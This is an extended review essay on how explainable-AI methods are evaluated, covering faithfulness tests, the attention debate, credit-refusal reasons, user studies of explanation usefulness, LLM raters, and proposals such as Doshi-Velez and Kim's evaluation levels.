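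A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argued that even strict faithfulness can be worthless. It examined two-stage text models, in which a selector picks some words and a predictor then sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably used nothing else.

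But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through which words it selects. For example, it might pick words near the start of a film review if the review is positive and words near the end if it is negative. The selected words would be the predictor's real input, but their meaning would play no part in its decision. To check whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one model, it guessed correctly on about 69% of film reviews, where chance would give 50%. They acknowledged that this does not prove the predictor used the positions, but it does show that the usual definition of faithfulness would not rule that out.

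"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with Their Social Attribution" calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposes adding a requirement that the model work the way people take its explanation to mean. For example, readers who see highlighted words assume that the meaning of those words influenced the model's decision, so under this requirement the model should actually use their meaning.

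Shanklin and colleagues build on this idea to explain why tests conflict. They treat faithfulness as a kind of accuracy, which requires a definite claim, but a list of features is ambiguous. It can mean that the output depended on those features, which comprehensiveness measures, or that they were enough to produce the output, which sufficiency measures. The evaluator also has to decide which altered inputs are relevant and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that the tests differ in these choices.

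All eight tests evaluate an explanation by the model's outputs. Someone who wants an explanation to match the model's internal computation may disagree about what faithfulness is, not just how to specify it. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such disagreements are possible but think they do not explain the conflicts among these eight tests.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers who study language models have argued for years about what an explanation based on attention would have to do, and they still haven't settled it. Many text models compute an *attention weight* for each word. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average its internal representations of the words. A large weight can look like a sign that the word was important.

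Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for reading the weights this way. The weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently for recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

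Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on the definition of explanation. They accepted the correlations but criticised the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without changing the parts of the network that normally compute them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so Jain and Wallace could adjust 179 numbers while trying to preserve a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a model's weights can be *an* explanation even if other weights would have given the same result.

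To make a fairer comparison, they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights were generally less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and measured how well it predicted the correct label. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

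| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes in hospital notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful on these two datasets, although the two sets of weights did equally well on hospital notes about anaemia. This suggests that the original weights are not arbitrary. But the test measures whether they pick out words that help to predict the correct label, not whether the original network relied on those words, so it is closer to Haufe and colleagues' standard than to faithfulness.

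In another of their experiments, on news articles, a network forced to give every word the same weight scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. When the weights make almost no difference to performance, as with this data, they cannot explain much about it.

The two papers agree on most of the facts but draw different conclusions from them. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace measured, and both teams found that different attention weights can produce much the same predictions. Jain and Wallace wanted to identify the words responsible for an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation, but do not rule out attention as a plausible one. Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's argument relies on comparing explanations of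 similar decisions, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's relies more on comparing whole models.

Later papers did not settle the debate. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) introduced another criterion, whether attention increases people's trust in and reliance on a model, and concluded from experiments with people that it does not. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. The narrower question of whether a trained network could reach similar predictions with different weights did get an answer within months, because both sides knew what would count as an answer.

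### Choosing a reference applicant

A specific setting can supply some of the missing criteria. For American credit-refusal notices, for example, the official commentary requires the principal reasons to describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty and the commentary remain in force.

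To find the principal reasons, a bank has to compare the applicant with someone. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using an approved *reference applicant* and dividing the difference between the two scores among the factors. A different reference applicant can change the reasons even when the factors do not interact.

Suppose a bank scores risk in points. It adds 1 point for each percent of available credit in use and 20 for each missed payment, subtracts 4 for each year of credit history, and lends to anyone with 15 points or fewer. An applicant uses 60% of her credit, has missed one payment and has a five-year history. She scores 60 points, so the bank refuses her.

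| Reference | Credit in use | History | Missed payments | Points from credit use | Points from short history | Points from missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant just within the limit | 35% | 7 years | 0 | **25** | 8 | **20** |
| Average of all applicants | 45% | 12 years | 0.4 | **15** | **28** | 12 |
| Strong applicant | 20% | 20 years | 0 | **40** | **60** | 20 |

The bold figures mark the two largest factors. When she is compared with people who only just qualified, her main problems are high credit use and a missed payment. When she is compared with either of the other references, her main problem is a short history, and the missed payment is not one of the two largest factors. All the figures are correct, and Shapley values and occlusion give the same ones because the factors do not interact.

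Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the application rather than approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who just qualified. One purpose of the notice is also to show applicants where they fell short. The official commentary lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an acceptable method. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but their published example uses a much stronger one, with a favourable value for every factor.

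This is a good argument, but the law does not require its conclusion. The commentary also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, which gives different reasons in the table. Shanklin and colleagues also could not derive a rule from the setting for factors that interact, as in their earlier example of short history and high utilisation. The purpose of a notice can therefore rule out some tests and still leave several that a reasonable bank could use.

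### When plurality is legitimate

Philosophers of science have long accepted that one event can have several good explanations. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, give the example of a rainbow. One explanation derives it from the laws of optics, while another follows sunlight through the raindrops. They want XAI to accept several explanations too, but they also expect each method to give consistent results and different methods to agree in comparable contexts.

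This suggests that two tests can both be legitimate if they check different claims and their users state which claim each one checks. For example, an engineer looking for data-entry errors and a doctor looking for risk factors can disagree about the machine's error without either being mistaken. But if two procedures estimate the same quantity and get different results, at least one of them is inaccurate, even if their users work in different contexts.

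Much of the disagreement in XAI falls between these cases, because researchers have not stated the claim precisely enough to tell which case applies. Stating it precisely often lets them settle the dispute by calculation. Suppose the bank's notice means that the applicant would have got the loan if she had matched the average applicant just within the limit on the two factors it names. If it names credit use and missed payments, matching them removes 45 points and leaves her with 15, so the bank would lend and the claim is true. If it names short history and credit use, matching them removes 33 points and leaves her with 27, so the claim is false. The second notice would be true if it meant matching the strong applicant instead, but she would need another 15 years of credit history to benefit from it.

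## Do explanations that look right or score well help people?

A true explanation can still be useless, such as a notice that an applicant needs 15 more years of credit history. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they do with it.

Researchers test whether explanations help people in three main ways. If a loan officer uses her bank's model, for example, they can ask her to predict the model's output for a new application, count how many of the model's mistakes she catches, or check whether explanations improve her final decisions.

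Measures of error detection and overall accuracy can conflict. Suppose the model decides 80 of 100 applications correctly, and explanations prompt the officer to overrule 12 of its 20 mistakes. If she also overrules 15 correct decisions, she ends up with 77 right, three fewer than if she had accepted every output.

### Readable models and unusual apartments

Readable models are faithful by construction, so they are a good way to test whether faithful explanations are useful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices in New York. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features. For ordinary apartments, every version gave the same prediction,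 so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following them would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants' final estimates.

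The last apartment tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than people who did not, even though those coefficients showed the cause of the error. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

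The later experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople with a few minutes of practice, and a loan officer who uses the same model every day might learn to read it better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that replacing SHAP with an additive model will help users.

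### Proxy tasks and preferences

Researchers often ask people to predict a model's output because this is easier to arrange than a real decision. The prediction is then a *proxy task*, a simplified substitute for the real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether proxy tasks give the same results as real decisions.

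Both experiments used photographs of 24 meals and the question of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI answered 75% of the questions correctly. It explained its answers by either showing four similar plates or listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people gave their own answer, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

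| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | **62%** | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decisions | 37% | **63%** |
| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of own decisions when the AI was wrong | **63%** | 48% |

People making real decisions were better at noticing when the AI was wrong if they saw similar plates rather than lists of ingredients, yet they preferred and trusted the lists more. Neither their preferences nor the proxy task, which showed no difference in performance, predicted which explanation would help them catch errors.

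Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can accept its advice on a decision without doing so. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eight of the 11 people who made the same decisions while thinking aloud preferred the similar plates. Thinking aloud probably made them study the explanations.

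Explanations did help in this experiment. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But even with explanations, they did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. The gain from explanations is also less certain than its p-value of 0.02 implies, because only 19 people received advice without explanations and the test treated all 24 answers from each person as independent. However, the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

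### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared faithfulness scores directly with usefulness. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from the 723 who passed their screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the model's outputs for seven new images. The new images came without heatmaps, because a heatmap that gave away the output would help people guess it without teaching them anything about the model.

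The usefulness score is

accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them,

combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

In one of the three tasks, a model distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. In another, a model distinguished the leaves of two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. Bold figures mark results significantly better than those with no explanation.

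| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The benefit could be large. In the last round on huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the outputs, compared with 63% for those who had trained without explanations. But the best method depended on the task, and no method helped on the fox task.

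Colin and colleagues scored each method with the deletion test, a measure of faithfulness, and found, if anything, a weak negative relationship with usefulness. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. A good deletion score is therefore a poor reason to expect a method to help anyone. The result does not prove that faithfulness is unimportant, because the comparison covers only six methods and one test, and the deletion test is itself sensitive to the baseline and to strange inputs.

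Their preferred explanation for the fox results is that a heatmap shows where the model's evidence was but not what it was. A highlighted ear could mean that the model relied on its shape, size or colour. In support, they found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox photographs. If they are right, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would fail on that task.

### Finding a fault that nobody has named

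Developers often hope explanations will reveal a *spurious correlation*, a feature that tracks the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. A hospital's tag on an X-ray is an example. The husky task suggests that explanations can help, but the background in that task was a conspicuous clue that participants saw repeatedly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user does not know what to look for.

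Researchers trained image models to rely on a shortcut signal, which was a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that lacked it. They counted the model as faulty if its predictions for more than 85% of those images switched to the class associated with the signal.

Attribution methods usually highlighted a visible tag when the faulty model used it. They also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model ignored it, which would cause false alarms. On images without a tag, the explanations gave no clear sign that the model was faulty. The blurred background was hard to detect in every condition.

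In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
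|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept-based explanations rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user defines, so it suits someone who already has a suspicion to test.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, but the ratings are slightly more encouraging. Even without one, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, but not enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

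*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Such a score can show that explanations contain a usable signal, but finding out whether a busy engineer would notice it requires a user study.

### What the pooled studies find

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on its task, so it helps to combine many experiments. Whether explanations help then depends on what they are compared with. Suppose the loan officer gets 70 of 100 decisions right alone, 74 with the model's advice and 77 with advice and explanations, while the model alone gets 80. The explanations help her get three more decisions right than advice alone, but the bank would still do better by letting the model decide.

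In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. In a comparison of 4,589 participants, people given AI advice with explanations did better on average than people given no help. In a comparison of 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the same advice improved average performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference.

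*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) used the tougher comparison. It reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues examined whether results differed when participants learned the correct answer after each case. They measured performance with Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations by which the pair beats the better one alone.

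| Studies with explanations | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback on correct answers | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback plausibly matters because an explanation rarely proves that an output is right or wrong. The officer has to learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes, and to do that she must find out which outputs were wrong. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

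The evidence for a benefit is tentative. The interval for studies with feedback includes zero, only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally. Studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same when the team adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time. Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the settings where people most want explanations. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

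In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a large language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, and decisions took longer. If an explanation is persuasive whether or not the prediction is correct, it gives readers little help in telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

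*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that explaining an AI's overall logic helped domain experts decide when to use it. In two experiments with financial incentives, experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to the AI. Those who first received the explanation became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. Deciding when to delegate is a different task from checking the AI's individual outputs.

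### Agreement with reasons that people have marked

Researchers often avoid user studies by having people mark the right reasons once and then scoring explanations by how well they match those reasons, as *Rule of Thumb* does in its court-appeals test. The score is easy to compute, but it measures only plausibility.

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. If explanations were scored by how well they matched a radiologist's marking of the knee joint, a false explanation that highlighted the joint would get a perfect score, while a true one that highlighted the tag would get zero. An engineer who chose an explanation method by this score would pick the one that hides the model's fault.

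As Colin and colleagues point out, the score assumes that the model relies on the same features as people. If an experimenter has built the model to rely on a particular feature, marking that feature does test faithfulness. Otherwise, a mismatch could mean that either the explanation or the model is wrong, and the score doesn't show which.

Asking people which explanation they prefer leads to a similar problem. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for photographs of animals. They also listed the body parts they considered important for recognising each animal, and their choices correlated with what they expected to see, such as an elephant's trunk or a zebra's stripes. If a network recognised zebras by the grass behind them, an accurate explanation would have got poor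 ratings.

### Language models as judges

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in place of human raters. GPT-5.4 received a description of a prediction task and an explanation, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. It rated each explanation from the perspectives of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. To check the ratings, the team asked 48 adults recruited online to rate some of the same explanations. GPT-5.4's average ratings and the human averages had a rank correlation of 0.693.

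This correlation shows that the language model can predict people's impressions. It cannot show that highly rated explanations are useful, because the participants did not use them to predict outputs, catch errors or make decisions. In the food experiment, people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching errors, so a language model that reproduced their preferences perfectly would have recommended the less useful ones.

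The figure is limited evidence even about impressions. It comes from 32 pairs of average ratings, covering four text explanations on eight qualities, and all four explain a single case of predicting whether a customer will leave a telephone company. Combining the qualities can also inflate the correlation. If people and the language model both rate the explanations as clear but not very actionable, their ratings will correlate even if they differ on which explanation is clearest.

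Someone choosing between explanations needs the language model's ranking to match the human ranking on each quality, but that agreement varies widely. The correlation is 1.000 for simplicity and −0.894 for actionability, where the model nearly reversed the human order. Each figure is based on only four explanations, and two random orderings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues rightly treat the figures as exploratory.

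The faithfulness ratings are the hardest to defend. Neither the participants nor the language model could run the prediction model on altered inputs, so they could not directly check whether an explanation was faithful. Across a larger set of SHAP and LIME explanations, the language model's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with a deletion test, where a positive correlation would indicate agreement. Problems with the deletion test may partly explain this result. But the prompt also named the explanation method, and differences between methods accounted for most of the variation in these ratings, with SHAP rated highest. The language model may have based its ratings on SHAP's reputation, which could be tested simply by removing the names from the prompt.

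The ratings correlated strongly with how stable the explanations were (0.749 on one measure), though Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may only reflect SHAP doing better than LIME on both ratings and stability. They recommend using the language model to screen explanations before human studies. That seems reasonable for finding explanations that readers would struggle to follow, but not for choosing the one that would help them most.

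### What better evidence would cost

The inventor of an explanation method can fairly object that no single user study would settle whether it is useful. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that the relevant criteria depend on the purpose. An engineer looking for bugs may insist on a faithful explanation, while a layperson making a decision may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter. Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs to know how uncertain it is, and asking people to predict a model's output does not measure whether an explanation tells them that. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation, also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

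The heatmap experiments support this: plain gradients were among the least useful methods for huskies and among the most useful for leaves. This is a good reason not to generalise from one study, and an even stronger reason not to generalise from a faithfulness score that involves no task.

Studies with laypeople are often affordable. Colin and colleagues put the cost at $50 per method and task, so testing six methods on three tasks would cost about $900. But preparing them takes time. For the animal survey, Stefanowski reports that a pilot study was needed to find suitable animals, and that the heatmaps had to be redrawn in a common format because the differences between the originals confused people.

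Experts are much harder to recruit. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, searched five databases for work published from 2018 to 2023 and found 42 studies in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Few tested whether their results were statistically significant, and many assessed one method without comparing it with anything. Babakov and colleagues think this has led to overly optimistic conclusions.

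Good expert studies are rare because they need many participants, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose explanations raise doctors' accuracy from 68% to 74%, the same gain as in the food experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study of just one method on one task needs about 890 decisions with explanations and another 890 without. If each doctor judges 24 cases, that takes about 75 doctors, and probably more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike.

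Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow research down. They want cheaper tests that correctly predict how people will perform in real use. To develop such a test, researchers would still need some studies with experts, because they would have to compare the test's predictions with experts' actual decisions.

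## What did proposals for a rigorous science of interpretability ask for?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 proposal centred on checking tests without human subjects against simple experiments with people, and checking those experiments against ones with experts doing real work. At the time, researchers usually either showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable, or declared a type of model, such as rule lists, interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model of that type.

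Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers cannot use that notion to judge whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or to compare a model that uses few features with one that matches each case to a few typical examples.

### When people need an explanation

Many systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes do little harm or because people have studied the problem and tested the system enough to trust it. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite software that places advertisements, sorts post or prevents aircraft collisions.

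They argue that interpretability is needed because of *incompleteness*, meaning that the formal statement of a problem leaves out something people care about. The bank's training procedure, for instance, minimises errors in predicting who will repay. The bank also wants to treat applicants fairly, but it cannot list in advance every way a model might discriminate. An explanation might reveal a form of discrimination that nobody thought to test for. Similarly, a clinical system may be designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the treatment.

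Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. If the bank has data on only a few self-employed applicants, its predictions for them will be uncertain, but a statistician can estimate how uncertain. A margin of error can't account for a kind of unfairness that the bank left out of the problem.

Explanations are hard to evaluate because people need them partly when they cannot fully define success, yet researchers need such a definition to measure whether explanations help. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault in a model and testing whether people notice it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image models. The result then applies only to faults that resemble the planted one.

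### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers review applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers use explanations to predict the model's decisions |
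| Functionally-grounded | None | A formal proxy | A program counts the rules in each explanation |

Application-grounded studies give the strongest evidence because they measure how well people do the task the system is meant to support. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted these studies to include explanations written by people, for comparison. If a colleague's note helps a loan officer catch eight mistakes and a SHAP chart helps her catch three, the chart helps but is still a poor explanation.

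Human-grounded studies are cheaper and suit more general questions, such as which explanations people can understand under time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The experiments with photographs of meals later showed that participants' preferences and predictions can both be misleading.

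Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted tests without people mainly when earlier experiments had validated the proxy. For example, if experiments showed that loan officers can follow lists of up to seven rules, a researcher could look for more accurate seven-rule lists without recruiting anyone. They also allowed such tests for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

By this standard, the deletion test would not qualify as a proxy for usefulness on Colin and colleagues' heatmap tasks, though it might still be a reasonable test of faithfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that, in general, the evaluation should match the claim, so researchers who claim to help loan officers need to study loan officers or people doing something very similar.

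### A matrix of tasks and methods

Their most ambitious idea was a large table with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. One cell might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

Once researchers had filled enough cells, they could use *matrix factorisation*, a technique that also predicts which films a viewer will like. It gives each task t and each method m a short list of numbers, chosen so that

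performance(t, m) ≈ uₜ₁vₘ₁ + uₜ₂vₘ₂ + …

Each position in these lists is a hidden dimension. If a few dimensions fit the whole table well, they can also predict its empty cells. The figures in this invented example are extra correct decisions per 100.

| Task | Notice with two reasons | Full set of curves | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer reviews one refusal | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Auditor looks for discrimination | 2 | 10 | 4 |
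| Nurse checks one prescription | 13 | 8 | ? |

If two dimensions are enough, the nurse's row must be a combination of the other two. It equals one and a half times the loan officer's row plus half the auditor's, since 12 + 1 = 13 and 3 + 5 = 8. The missing figure should therefore be 9 + 2 = 11, so the hospital has little reason to expect similar cases to work better than the notice.

Researchers would still have to work out what the dimensions mean. In this example, one might be time pressure and the other might be the need for an overall picture. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that tasks may also differ in the user's expertise and in what the problem statement leaves out. Explanations may differ in the kind and number of their basic units, how they organise and combine those units, and how they present uncertainty. Experiments with lay people could test these guesses cheaply, for example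 by changing only the time limit.

Filling the table would be expensive, as Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged. By the rough calculation for doctors above, detecting a six-point gain takes about 890 decisions in each group. Testing ten methods on ten tasks, with a group without explanations for each task, would therefore take about 98,000 expert decisions. Factorisation reduces the number of cells that researchers must fill, but the figures in those cells must be reliable. Researchers would also need a common scale for tasks as different as approving loans and making scientific discoveries.

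Still, the matrix addresses fragmentation, because researchers who disagree about what an explanation is could all add results to it, provided they used the same tasks and measured performance the same way.

### Separating the goals and the errors

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" refers to several different ideas. People wanted it for trust, clues about causes, models that keep working in new conditions, useful information and fair decisions. Lipton wanted researchers to say which of these they were after before calling a model interpretable.

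Even a single goal, such as trust, can have several meanings. If trusting the bank's model means believing that it is accurate, an accuracy figure is enough. If it means being willing to hand over decisions, the loan officer also needs to know which cases the model gets wrong. She loses little by delegating if it fails only on cases that she would also get wrong, but she should keep supervising it if it fails on cases she finds easy.

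Lipton also distinguished between understanding a whole model at once, understanding each of its parts, and understanding its training procedure. A huge decision tree may have simple parts and still be too big for anyone to follow, so he denied that trees, rule lists and linear models are inherently interpretable. Simple parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems.

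Goals can conflict too. Lipton notes that applicants can improve their debt ratio, a factor in American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Doing so does not make them better able to repay. An explanation that tells them how to raise their scores may therefore help them while making the scores less accurate.

In *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) reduced the criteria to three. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures relationships in the data. *Descriptive accuracy*, which is close to faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation has *relevancy* if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they care about.

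One of their examples shows why accuracy about the model and the data may not be enough. Researchers trained an additive model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the data because they had received aggressive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed that care could have denied it to the patients it was keeping alive. Because the model was readable, the researchers noticed the problem and could correct it.

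Murdoch and colleagues consider a new method an improvement if it does better on at least one criterion without "unduly harming" the others. This standard would stop researchers from presenting a new kind of heatmap as progress just because it is new. But it doesn't settle cases where a method gains relevancy and loses some descriptive accuracy, because reviewers can disagree about whether the loss is undue.

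One suggested way to measure descriptive accuracy is to invent a rule, generate data from it and train a model until its predictions are nearly perfect. A good explanation of the model should then recover parts of the rule. But a model can sometimes predict almost perfectly without learning the rule. If income and savings rise and fall together, the model may use savings even though the rule uses income, and the test would penalise an explanation that correctly identified savings. Making the features independent avoids this problem but makes the data less realistic.

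They think the strongest evidence of a method's relevancy is that it solves a real problem. They cite a method that identified gene interactions in fruit-fly embryos with 80% accuracy.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed misleading conclusions on untested intuitions. They thought attractive pictures made this worse, and advised researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels. They mainly asked for specific hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong, and showed how to strengthen a hypothesis about neurons (the small computing units of a neural network) that respond to a particular feature.

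| Strength | Hypothesis, in simplified form |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Such neurons are the foundation of how networks function |
| Weak | If they are important, we should be able to find them |
| Average | If accuracy depends on them, switching them off should reduce it |
| Strong | Switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and by more for neurons that respond more selectively. If the network relies more on a pattern spread across many neurons, removing that pattern should do more damage |

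The weak version is testable, but finding such neurons doesn't show that the network relies on them. One team found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text, but when another team switched it off, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. The strong version also includes a rival explanation and a different predicted result for it.

The same approach works for claims about users. "Our explanations make lending more transparent" is too vague to refute. A better hypothesis is that loan officers who see the explanations will overrule more of the model's mistakes than officers who see only its scores, without overruling more of its correct decisions.

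Researchers could start doing this at once, without agreeing on what an explanation is. But it would not end fragmentation. If two teams test clear claims with different tasks and measures, readers may still be unable to tell whose method is better.

### Definitions before methods

In a 2026 position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field "inverted the natural research order" by developing methods before it had clear goals. They divide the missing work into definitions, properties, evaluations and applications. Each depends logically on the one before, but researchers don't have to work in that order. For example, a team can start from a hospital's practical problem, as long as it eventually defines what it is trying to explain and to whom.

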